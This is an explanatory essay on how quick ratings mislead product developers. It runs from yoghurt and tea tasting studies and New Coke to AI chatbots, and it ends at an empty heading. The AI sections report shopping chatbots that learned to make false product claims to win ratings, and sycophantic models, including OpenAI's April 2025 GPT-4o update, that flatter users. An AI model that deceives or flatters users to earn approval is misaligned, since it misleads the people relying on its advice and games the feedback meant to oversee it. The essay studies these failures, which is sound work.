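Even the right tasters can mislead a company if they judge a product too soon. Most taste tests take minutes, but buyers eat a whole pot of yoghurt before deciding whether to buy another. Researchers measure the difference by comparing people's quick ratings with how much they eat, or with what they think of the product after weeks of use.

### From a mouthful to a full portion

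In *Laboratory hedonic ratings as predictors of consumption*, Zandstra, de Graaf and colleagues (1999) gave 36 people, mostly young women, yoghurts with 1, 5.9, 10, 17.6 and 30 percent sugar. The participants rated each yoghurt's pleasantness on a ten-point scale in four tests, in which they spat out a taste, swallowed a taste, ate 300 grams, or ate as much as they liked. The researchers also measured how much each person ate in the last test.

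| Test | Best sugar level | Correlation of ratings with amount eaten freely |
|---|---|---|
| Taste and spit | 10 percent | 0.45 |
| Taste and swallow | 5.9 percent | 0.62 |
| Eat 300 grams | 5.9 percent | 0.75 |
| Eat freely | 5.9 percent | 0.81 |

These results directly measure the gap between a proxy score, the quick rating, and the amount eaten, which the researchers measured separately and which stands in for the true value. A company that relied on the taste-and-spit test would make its yoghurt with 10 percent sugar, although the same people preferred 5.9 percent when they ate a portion. The taste-and-spit ratings accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in how much people ate (the square of the correlation), and the ratings from free eating accounted for about 66 percent.

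The yoghurts tasted equally sweet to people in all four tests, so the change was in how much sweetness they liked. A trained panel that measured only sweetness would have missed this change.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers tested nothing between 5.9 and 10 percent. The 0.81 also makes the longest test look better than it is, because the ratings and the amounts came from the same sitting. Still, swallowing a taste was enough to shift the optimum, so a company could avoid much of this error at little expense by having tasters swallow their samples. Drewnowski's students spat theirs out, so their predicted optimum of 13 percent sugar may be too high for a full portion. People often attribute New Coke's failure to the same kind of error in sip tests.

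These correlations describe which yoghurt a given person eats more of. They don't imply that people who like sweeter samples eat more sweet food in general. Čad, van der Kruijssen and colleagues compared three measures of sweet taste liking with people's intake of sugar and sweet foods and found little connection (*Three independent measures of sweet taste liking have weak and inconsistent associations*).

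### Eating the same food for weeks

Liking can keep changing long after the first portion. In *Food Reward Matters*, a lecture at Wageningen University, Zandstra (2018) explains that people often get bored of new products, while their liking for staples such as bread and milk stays steady. Liking can also rise, for example when people learn to associate a food's taste with feeling pleasantly full, which usually takes 3 to 15 servings.

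People can tire of a meal within days. In *The effects of variety and monotony on food acceptance and intake* (Meiselman et al., 2000), people who were served the same midday meal for five days came to like it less and ate less of it. Liking and intake did not fall during a week of varied meals.

People who tire of a food don't always eat less of it. In *Effects of repeat consumption on pleasantness, preference and intake* (Hetherington, Bell and Rolls, 2000), 21 volunteers ate chocolate or french fries every day for 15 days. Their ratings fell for chocolate but not for fries. They ate chocolate less often outside the laboratory, but still ate as much of it in the laboratory as before. How much someone eats at one sitting is therefore an imperfect measure of lasting satisfaction, and this limitation also applies to the yoghurt study.

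*Is variety the spice of life?* (2011) suggests that enjoyment may fall little or not at all if people wait long enough before having the same thing again. But a week was not long enough for one meat sauce. When 105 people ate it at home once a week for ten weeks, boredom rose and liking fell. One group always got the same flavour, a second got one of three flavours at random, and a third chose among the three. Both changes were largest in the single-flavour group, which also ate less than the group with a choice. Shoppers can switch flavours, so they would probably get less bored than the single-flavour group did.

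Chung and Vickers found the sugar level that people liked best in tea, then had one group drink tea at that level and another drink a less sweet version for six weeks (*Influence of sweetness on the sensory-specific satiety and long-term acceptability of tea*, 2007). Liking for the less sweet tea rose over that time. The researchers had hoped to predict such changes with a quick test of sensory-specific satiety, the drop in a food's appeal while someone is consuming it, but the test did not predict the rise.

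In *Long-term acceptability and choice of teas differing in sweetness* (2007), 28 tea drinkers ranked three kinds of tea, each at two sweetness levels, and then picked one to drink in each of 20 sessions. They came to like the less sweet teas more and grew tired of the sweeter ones, but they didn't choose the less sweet teas more often. One possible reason is that they still preferred the sweeter teas, though by a smaller margin, and kept choosing their favourites.

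Initial liking predicted the choices of about half the tea drinkers, so a company could not have relied on a first tasting to predict everyone's choices. Some participants switched constantly, some never switched, and others came to like a tea over time.

### What does a home-use test add?

Home-use tests, in which people use a product at home for days or weeks before judging it, can reveal differences that even trained tasters miss. FoodNavigator's *Repeated exposures may offer better measure of consumer liking* describes a study in which Kinnear and de Kock replaced the citric acid in a sports drink with one of four other acids. Ten trained tasters reported no differences from the original. But over two weeks of repeated drinking, the preferences of 128 consumers shifted away from the drinks they had preferred at first and toward the others. The shift became clear only in the third laboratory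 session.

A conference abstract on a similar trial, *Effect of repeated exposure on consumer preferences for sports drinks*, reports a smaller effect. People who took home the drink with fumaric acid had no significant preference at the start but ended up ranking it among the worst. People who took home other versions showed no clear shift.

Repeated use can also reveal properties that a taste test would miss because they have no taste. Zandstra describes a study in which people alternated for two weeks between two yoghurt drinks that they liked equally. They didn't know that one contained more energy. Afterwards they chose that drink more often and said it made them feel better and fuller.

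A food's early lead in liking can also disappear. In a ten-week trial, 89 non-vegetarians ate chicken, tofu or the meat substitute Quorn with 20 home meals. According to Faunalytics' *Are Meat Substitutes Liked Better Over Time?*, people preferred chicken at first but grew bored with all three foods, and by the end the differences in liking were no longer statistically significant. Individual liking rose most often in the tofu group. With about 30 people per food, the trial could have missed a modest remaining preference for chicken.

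Home-use tests are slow and expensive, and Zandstra points out that researchers can't be sure who tasted the product or under what circumstances. The setting also affects the score. In one study she cites, the same chicken dish scored about a point higher on a nine-point scale in a four-star restaurant than in an army training camp. A company should therefore compare a new recipe's home score with another recipe's home score, not with a laboratory score. Some researchers instead use video and smells to imitate a kitchen in the laboratory, which makes the setting more realistic but doesn't reproduce weeks of use.

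None of these studies compared home-use scores with sales. They show that repeated use can change people's preferences, which is a good reason to test for it, but they don't show that companies using home-use tests launch more successful products.

### Judging AI advice after seeing the result

Raters usually judge an AI's answer as soon as they have read it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards misleading advice. A rater who hasn't yet acted on the advice has to predict how it will turn out, and the answer can influence that prediction. If a chatbot exaggerates a television's merits, the customer expects to be happy with the television and rates the chatbot highly.

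To test this, the researchers trained shopping chatbots using a language model that played the customer. Each customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the products' features. A customer who bought nothing got a true utility of 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. For a suitable product,

utility = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

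so a customer who paid $1,000 when an $800 television would have done got 0.8. As the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. This is overoptimization with a known cause, because the chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

The proposed remedy shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. A language model that hasn't read the chatbot's sales pitch simulates what happens after the purchase, so the chatbot can't improve its score by distorting the prediction. The method can therefore help even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. But if the simulation leaves out a defect, the evaluator won't learn about it.

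Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. Participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated their chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
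|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 percent | 23 percent |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, but their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first rating did not correlate significantly with what they gained.

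The participants shopped to meet requirements that the researchers had assigned, and they learned the outcome during the same session. The experiment therefore shows the value of revealing hidden facts, like the energy content of the yoghurt drinks. It provides little evidence about boredom, which a simulated outcome would reveal only if the simulation included weeks of use.

A cheaper approach is to ask raters to think ahead. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked raters to imagine someone following each piece of advice for several months, then rank the answers by long-run benefit. This directs raters' attention to long-run benefit, but they still have to guess the outcome.

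Users won't necessarily discover bad advice just by using a chatbot for longer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who never learned whether an assistant had been right did not adjust their reliance on it over repeated conversations. The assistant's arguments moved their confidence by 43 to 46 percentage points regardless of its track record. When people got feedback, their reliance on better and worse assistants diverged.

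*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a group of about 50 in which users had sent messages that the chatbot drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, writing comments such as "it wasn't me". In a similar number of cases, users acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed. Most of them still believed the theories afterwards, so asking those users for a later rating would not have exposed the error. The researchers could see regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed many cases.

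### Following AI users for days and weeks

A few recent studies have tracked the same chatbot users over time. The shortest, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose, whether or not it personalized its answers. A developer who compares first-day ratings of a new model with regular users' ratings of an old one could therefore underrate the new model.

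One personalized chatbot also did worse at first. On the first day, people who used a version given their survey answers were less willing to take its advice than people who used the ordinary version. The researchers estimate that this gap roughly halved by the fifth day.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that people rated warm versions of a language model as more engaging than cold ones at first, but the gap shrank over four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth.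 Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones.

As with the sweeter teas, the early favourite stayed ahead, but its lead shrank. A short test would have correctly identified the more engaging chatbot but exaggerated its lead. Helpfulness ratings were more dependable. Warm and cold versions scored almost the same, and the difference between them did not change significantly over the month. But conversations about personal problems were rated less helpful over time relative to political ones, by about 0.28 points per session.

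Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of participants wanted a chatbot more while liking it less. Like the people who kept eating chocolate after it had lost some of its appeal, these users show that continued use doesn't prove satisfaction. Preference votes don't always predict continued use, either. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), long waits made people less likely to keep asking a chatbot questions, but their votes did not reflect this.

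The appeal of sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with or flattering its users, may not wear off in the same way. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some talked every other day to a sycophantic chatbot and others to a neutral or challenging one, while a control group used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful, and they felt increasingly understood. But they were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

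That difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. If it is real, a longer test with questions only about the chatbot would still have missed it, because the harm appeared in people's relationships with others. A home-use test of a snack would have the same weakness if people rated its taste every day but never reported how well they ate at other meals.

Cost is one reason to prefer quick comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus for five sessions of about 26 minutes, or roughly $47,000 for the 999 people who finished. If comparing two answers takes a minute, the same money would buy about 140,000 comparisons. But a developer who spent nine-tenths of it on longer tests could still buy 14,000 comparisons with the rest. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, that reduction in comparisons would lower the ceiling on improvement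 only from 5.0σ to 4.5σ, if every comparison were relevant. The longer tests would help the developer check how well quick choices reflect the true value.

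## Why do products that win tests fail in the market?

Even a test that ran for months would show a company only how much people like a product. Sales also depend on its price, its advertising and whether local shops stock it, so a product can fail even if the panel judged it correctly. A company has to rule out these other causes before it blames its panel, which is difficult even for New Coke, a failure that people have studied for forty years.

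### How often do new products fail?

Product developers often hear that 80 percent or more of new products fail. Westworth's *Four fallacies that can make your idea fail* lists three competing figures: 95 percent, credited to the business scholar Clayton Christensen; 85 percent, from the research firm Nielsen; and 39 percent, from George Castellion and Stephen Markham. In *Perspective: New Product Failure Rates* (2013), Castellion and Markham call the claim of 80 percent or more a myth, because empirical studies since 1977 have found rates of 40 percent or less. They think the myth survives because people accept what everyone repeats and because some people benefit from it. Despite its title, Aronoff's *85 Percent of New Food Products Fail* says the real rate may be closer to 40 percent, and it ends by recommending a university course in product development.

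New supermarket goods do seem to fail more than 40 percent of the time. Dijksterhuis (2016) reports in *New product failure* that companies withdraw 50 to 75 percent of new consumer products, which fall far short of their financial targets. Anderson and colleagues found that 60 percent of new products disappeared from a convenience store chain within three years, and they cite other studies of packaged goods that imply failure rates of 53 to 90 percent. A rate of 80 percent is therefore possible for some kinds of groceries, but not a general rule.

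Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. The failed products in the convenience stores stayed on sale for an average of 85 weeks, and some manufacturers may have been satisfied with that. The rate also depends on when the counting starts. *Pre-Test-Market Models* (1983) evaluates ASSESSOR, a test in which people see advertisements for a new product and can then buy it in a simulated store. Of the products tested, 63 percent passed, and 66 percent of those went on to succeed in a test market, a trial sale in a limited area. Among products that reached the test market, the failure rate was 34 percent. If the products that ASSESSOR rejected also count as failures, it was

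1 − 0.63 × 0.66 ≈ 58 percent

### Does a market failure mean the panel was wrong?

The high failure rate of products that tested well cannot by itself show that the liking tests were at fault, though some food scientists treat it as evidence against them. In *ANS Responses and Facial Expressions Differentiate between the Taste of Commercial Breakfast Drinks*, de Wijk, He and colleagues (2014) started from this failure rate and looked for reasons why liking tests predict so poorly. They then measured tasters' heart rates and facial expressions as a possible improvement.

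Suppose 50 percent of shoppers have heard of a new yoghurt, 60 percent of those can find it in their shop, 30 percent of those try it, and 40 percent of those who try it buy it regularly. The yoghurt then has

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 3.6 percent

of shoppers as regular buyers. If the company halves its advertising and awareness falls to 25 percent, and if half the shops drop the product, only 0.9 percent will buy it regularly. The recipe is the same, and so is the panel's score. A taste panel provides information mainly about the last number, the share of triers who come back. ASTM's guide to unbranded tests makes the same reservation. According to ASTM, a preferred product has the potential to be chosen more often "when all other factors are equal".

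The ASSESSOR results suggest how much the other factors matter. The differences between its forecasts of market share and the shares in test markets had a standard deviation of 1.99 percentage points. When the researchers corrected the forecasts for each product's actual awareness and distribution, and for sampling, this fell to 1.12 points. The squares are 3.96 and 1.25, so about two-thirds of the squared error came from wrong assumptions about marketing and sampling. At most one-third came from misjudging how people would respond to the product itself. A blind taste test would probably forecast market share less accurately, because it leaves out the brands, prices and advertisements that ASSESSOR shows people.

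Companies can also ignore or misread a test that was right. Anderson and colleagues list several reasons why weak products get through, including managers who are already committed to a project and incentives that reward a launch more than a success. Dijksterhuis describes five possible contributors in how companies use behavioural science: departments that each study a different aspect of the consumer, senior managers who pay little attention to consumer behaviour, outdated ideas from popular science books, a definition of quality that leads companies to measure the wrong things, and a fear of trusting behavioural research. Only the problem with the definition of quality is a proxy failure. Dijksterhuis does not count how many products failed for each reason.

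### How well does liking predict choice?

*Evoked Emotions Predict Food Choice* (Dalenberg, Gutjar and colleagues, 2014) compared liking scores with later choices. The researchers had 123 people in the Netherlands taste seven unlabelled breakfast drinks by the spoonful and rate how much they liked each on a 100-point line. A week later, they tasted all seven again and picked one to have for breakfast.

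| Drink | Mean liking | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry and banana, no grains | 64.2 | 41.5 percent |
| Peach, no grains | 61.9 | 32.5 percent |
| Orange, mango and banana | 56.5 | 5.7 percent |
| Strawberry, kiwi and banana | 55.3 | 10.6 percent |
| Peach and apricot | 47.0 | 3.3 percent |
| Orange and banana | 43.1 | 2.4 percent |
| Forest fruit | 42.6 | 3.3 percent |

The liking scores put the drinks in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but were a poor guide to the size of the differences. The orange, mango and banana drink scored only 12 percent below the winner, but seven times as many people chose the winner. Each person picks only one drink, so few people choose a drink that many like second best, even though its average score is good.

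Predicting what a particular person would choose was harder. Dalenberg and colleagues found that liking alone fitted people's choices only moderately well. Emotion ratings, which people gave by scoring animated cartoon characters, did better. The two together identified the chosen drink for 54.5 percent of people, compared with 14 percent for guessing. The task was much easier than forecasting sales, because people had just tasted every drink again, paid nothing and saw no brands.

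Pohjanheimo, Koivuniemi and Castura (2026) ran a more realistic test, using actual purchases, in *Investigating sensory and non-sensory factors affecting consumer repurchases*. They had 100 people taste four new snacks blind and another 99 taste them after seeing the packaging, then tracked sales of the snacks in a cafeteria for 52 days. The taste tests correctly predicted which two snacks would sell most, although a random guess at the pair would be right one time in six. They did not predict which snack would have the highest repurchase rate. The researchers had expected the best seller to have it, but the runner-up in sales did. One explanation they offer is that the tasters had tried all four snacks, whereas cafeteria customers did not know how the snacks they hadn't tried tasted.

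Simulated stores have a longer record. *The ASSESSOR Pre-Test Market Evaluation System* credits the method with cutting failures in test markets by almost half and saving 100 client firms an estimated $120 million, after use on 450 products. The method's own developers reported these figures. If the figures are even roughly right, tests before launch are useful, but they don't separate the effect of taste from the effects of price, packaging and advertising.

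### The launch of New Coke

By 1985 Coca-Cola's lead over Pepsi had been shrinking for 15 years, and Pepsi was advertising its 52 to 48 percent win in blind taste tests called the Pepsi Challenge. *Big Launches are Hard to Predict* (Kohavi, 2024), summarizing Thomas Oliver's book on the episode, reports that in September 1984 Coca-Cola's technical staff produced a formula that beat Pepsi by six to eight points in blind tests. The old formula had lost by 10 to 15. Pepsi drinkers, who used to pick Pepsi over Coke by about 70 to 30, now picked the new drink half the time.

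Coca-Cola's *New Coke*, a history on the company's website, states that nearly 200,000 consumers took part in the taste tests. Luck cannot explain a result from a sample that large. Even if only a tenth of them had compared the final formula with Pepsi, the standard error of the share preferring the formula would have been about 0.35 percentage points.

The company also asked tasters whether they would buy the drink if it were Coca-Cola. Most said they would, though they expected to need time to get used to it. But about 10 to 12 percent were angry at the idea and said they might stop drinking Coke altogether. In focus groups, these people pressured the others and made the discussion more negative. Managers gave more weight to the surveys, in which people answered individually and sounded happier.

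Coca-Cola announced the new formula on April 23, 1985, and stopped making the old one later that week. In May, company officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Coke Fans in a Fizz Over New Formula*) that they expected a few loyal customers to resist at first and were confident of winning them over.

Early figures for New Coke looked good. Time's *All Afizz Over the New Coke* reported that Coke sales in May were 8 percent higher than a year before, double the normal growth rate. The company's surveys suggested that 120 million Americans had tried the drink and that 75 percent of them would buy it again, though the other 30 million did not say they would. The sales figure also included old Coke that was still on the shelves. Some customers were hoarding it, and one man in San Antonio bought $1,000 worth from a bottler, so the monthly total didn't separate sales to people stocking up on the old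 drink from sales to people who liked the new one.

By June the company's hotline was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change, and sales of the new drink were levelling off. On July 11, 79 days after the change, Coca-Cola announced it would bring back the old formula as Coca-Cola Classic. New Coke stayed on sale beside it. By the end of the year Classic was well ahead of both New Coke and Pepsi, and New Coke's market share fell to 3 percent. The company renamed it Coke II in 1990 and discontinued it in 2002.

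### Did small sips mislead the tasters?

The most popular explanation is that people like a sweet drink in a sip but tire of it in a full glass. In *Blink* (2005), Gladwell quotes market researchers who hold this view. One of them, Carol Dollard, had worked in product development at PepsiCo and had often seen sip tests and home-use tests give opposite results. The effect is real for some foods. The yoghurt tasters, for example, preferred less sugar when they ate a full portion.

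Coca-Cola knew about the problem and had answered the Pepsi Challenge with "One sip is not enough". Kohavi reports that the company also sent two cases of a trial drink to each of 200 households of heavy soft-drink users. The drink came in regular Coke bottles, and the company told the families only that it had been "processed differently". They approved overwhelmingly. The order of events in Kohavi's summary suggests that this was an earlier version of the formula, so the test doesn't prove that people would have liked a case of the final one, but it does make it hard to argue that the company relied on sips alone.

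The timing of the protests also doesn't fit this explanation. People who tire of a sweet drink should complain after several weeks of drinking it. But Rothman (2015), in *Here's What New Coke Tasted Like*, notes that consumers were already worried before New Coke went on sale that the company would "ruin a good thing". Pepsi's success doesn't fit either, because its sweetness was also supposed to have won the sip tests, yet shoppers were taking home more Pepsi than Coke. Excess sweetness might have contributed to the slowdown in June, but it can't explain why people objected to a drink they hadn't yet tasted.

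### Did the brand matter more than the taste?

A second explanation is that a drink's packaging affects how people think it tastes. The marketer Louis Cheskin proposed in the 1940s that tasters unconsciously transfer their feelings about a package to its contents. Researchers at the firm Cheskin founded told Gladwell that 7-Up drinkers found the drink more lemony when its label was more yellow. On this view, Coca-Cola was wrong to blame its recipe for its falling market share and to test the new recipe without the can.

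The tests of New Coke allow a partial check, because people knew different things in each of them.

| Test | What people knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tests, 1984 | No brands | The new formula beat Pepsi |
| Tests in the Southeast before launch | First nothing, then that it was a Coca-Cola product | A narrow preference for the new formula widened |
| 200 households before launch | Regular Coke bottles, "processed differently" | Overwhelming approval of a trial drink |
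| Blind tests after launch | No brands | New Coke still beat Pepsi |
| Branded tests after launch | Both brands | Pepsi won overwhelmingly |
| Wall Street Journal test, 1987 | No brands | New Coke came slightly ahead of Pepsi |

New Coke lost only when people knew what it was and that it had replaced the old drink. Before the launch, the Coca-Cola name had made the new formula more popular, so a branded taste test in 1984 would probably have encouraged the company to go ahead. The label mattered more than the taste, but its effect reversed when New Coke replaced the old drink.

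The 1987 test supports the view that people found New Coke's taste acceptable. Of 100 cola drinkers, most named Pepsi as their favourite, nearly all the rest named Classic, and only two named New Coke. When they tasted all three blind, New Coke finished slightly ahead of Pepsi, and many were angry to learn that they had not picked their usual brand. In a sample this small, a share of one-third has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the slight lead could easily be chance. But New Coke's share was still far above the 2% who had named it as their favourite.

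### What about people who lost their favourite drink?

The tasters had compared the old and new formulas, but the company decided to withdraw the old one. Carlton Curtis, Coca-Cola's director of corporate communications, came to believe that people were more upset about the withdrawal than about the taste of the new formula. The angry 10 to 12 percent were responding to the idea of the new formula as Coca-Cola, so critics go too far when they say, as they sometimes do, that nobody asked customers about losing the old drink. The company had a warning but no good way to weigh it against the tasters' approval.

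A count of preferences hides this kind of loss. Suppose 88 percent of drinkers would gain 0.3 points of liking from a new formula and 12 percent would lose 4 points if the old one disappeared. The new formula wins the vote by 88 to 12, but the average change is

0.88 × 0.3 − 0.12 × 4 ≈ −0.22

If the company sells both drinks, the 12 percent lose nothing and the average rises by 0.26. Coca-Cola had considered this option. Kohavi says it declined because two Cokes would split the brand's sales and might make Pepsi the best-selling soft drink, and because the company did not want its main product to be the one that came second on taste.

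The end of the protests fits this explanation well. New Coke was still in the shops after July 11, but the old drink was back, and grateful calls replaced angry ones. New Coke's later sales don't fit so well. If people had objected only to losing the old formula, those who preferred the new one should have kept buying it, and its share should not have fallen to 3 percent. The fall was partly due to distribution, since McDonald's went back to the old formula soon after its return. New Coke had also become something of a national joke, and many people may not have wanted to be seen with it.

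### Did the anger spread?

*Focus Group Composition in Heterogeneous Populations* (Deis, 2013) cites a 1992 article in which Robert Schindler argued that companies can use focus groups to estimate social influence. Coca-Cola's managers had discounted their focus groups because the angriest members swayed the others. The angriest customers could do the same outside the groups, where no moderator would restrain them.

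Deis's student thesis turns the idea into a model. Supporters of a change start with an average opinion of 1 and opponents with 0. People meet in random pairs, and after each conversation a person's opinion becomes

(own opinion × (c + t) + the other's opinion) / (c + t + 1)

where t is the number of earlier conversations and c is how firmly the person held their opinion at the start. In one of Deis's examples, c is 1 for supporters and 10 for opponents. A supporter who first talks to an opponent drops from 1 to 0.5, while the opponent rises only from 0 to 0.09.

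If 12 percent of people are opponents, as in Coca-Cola's research, the average opinion starts at 0.88 and eventually settles at about 0.75. Under these assumptions, a small, stubborn minority can lower the average noticeably, but most of the goodwill survives. If the opponents never change their minds, the average keeps falling, although it takes about 160 conversations per person to drop below 0.5. Heavy coverage of the protests in newspapers and on television may have had the effect of many conversations.

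The model also suggests mixing supporters and opponents in the same group. Researchers often separate people who are likely to dominate each other, but a group of only supporters or only opponents can't show what happens when the two meet. Deis shows that randomly chosen groups estimate the eventual consensus better as they get larger. Nobody has fitted the model to data from 1985, and the evidence that influence spread this way is mostly anecdotal. For example, Donald Keough, Coca-Cola's president, recalled that someone at his country club liked New Coke but refused to let the company know.

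### Which kind of proxy failure was it?

New Coke's blind taste tests are best described as a proxy that left out part of the drink's true value. They measured taste well, and later blind tests agreed with them, but they could not measure how customers would feel when the company took away a familiar drink, or how those feelings would spread. The withdrawal probably started the protests, and social influence and the brand made them larger. The surviving evidence is too limited to determine how much each contributed.

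This differs from overoptimization. If Coca-Cola had overoptimized its recipe, a version halfway between the old and the new should have done better. But announcing a switch to that version would probably have angered the same people, because they would still have lost the original. Later experiments suggest that a secret, gradual change might have avoided the protests, but as much because of the secrecy as the recipe.

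New Coke therefore only weakly supports the Hacker News post, which used it to explain why tuned AI models become tiresome. The studies of yoghurt and sweetened tea are better evidence.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 is a closer AI parallel to New Coke. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the previous default, from the menu. GPT-5 immediately ranked first in Chatbot Arena's blind votes. Like the cola tasters, the voters compared two options without considering the loss of one.

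Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that Plus subscribers could keep using it. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. On August 10 he said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on. Two days later GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

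OpenAI gave that notice on January 29, 2026, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because it also counts free users, who could not.

Old Coke outsold its replacement within months, while most ChatGPT users moved on from GPT-4o. The complaints about GPT-5 were also partly about a technical fault, which New Coke did not have. On GPT-5's first day, the system that sends each question to a suitable version of the model malfunctioned, which made the answers worse.

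The biggest difference is that cola drinkers who miss the old taste are good judges of that loss, while chatbot users may miss a model partly because it agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had already had to correct this tendency in GPT-4o in April 2025. Developers can learn from protests that their tests left something out, but not whether users were better off with what they lost.

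## What went wrong when ChatGPT was tuned on thumbs-up ratings?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Users who tried the update before launch had liked it, but some of OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and journalists later added details from employees.

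### What changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

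OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 2. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w)(2 − 1) + w(0 − 2) = 1 − 3w

The table shows the best tuned model when the original model gave both answers equally often and the KL penalty weight is 0.25.

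| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer's lead | How often the tuned model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 17 percent |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 69 percent |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 88 percent |

The primary signal prefers honesty in every row, but it counts for less as the weight on thumbs grows.

Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that usually train a reward model. Each one judges a single answer, so the rater's mood affects it more than it would a side-by-side comparison, and only users who bother to click leave one. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds it obvious why a frustrated user would press thumbs-down, but wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold-model experiments, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.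 ChatGPT users normally rate answers to their own prompts.

It is unclear how new it was to use these ratings in training. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a normal part of teaching its models, while the longer account calls the signal from them an addition.

### Good scores and a warning

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. Four employees said users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

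The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good too. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model before launch, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the update felt slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to praise users and prolong conversations, and had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the team's concerns never became a formal test result, but staff would then have understood the problem better than OpenAI's account suggests.

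OpenAI launched the update because test users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. If the test users liked flattery, as the earlier users had, OpenAI could not have detected the problem from their approval.

By then, OpenAI had also come to treat the number of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. Lambert rejects the suspicion that the company made the model flattering on purpose, and reports that people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading laboratories aren't thinking about user retention. Retention could still have influenced the model, because a company can train without aiming at retention and then choose the version that retains the most users.

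### Three days in public

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was also too flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

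OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But people objected during the first weekend, which doesn't fit this explanation well and makes the episode a poor example of the gradual tiring that the Hacker News post described. Perhaps the people who complained were different from those whose ratings favored the update in the A/B test. OpenAI published no ratings from after the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the average user disliked the update.

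### Why the testers and the users disagreed

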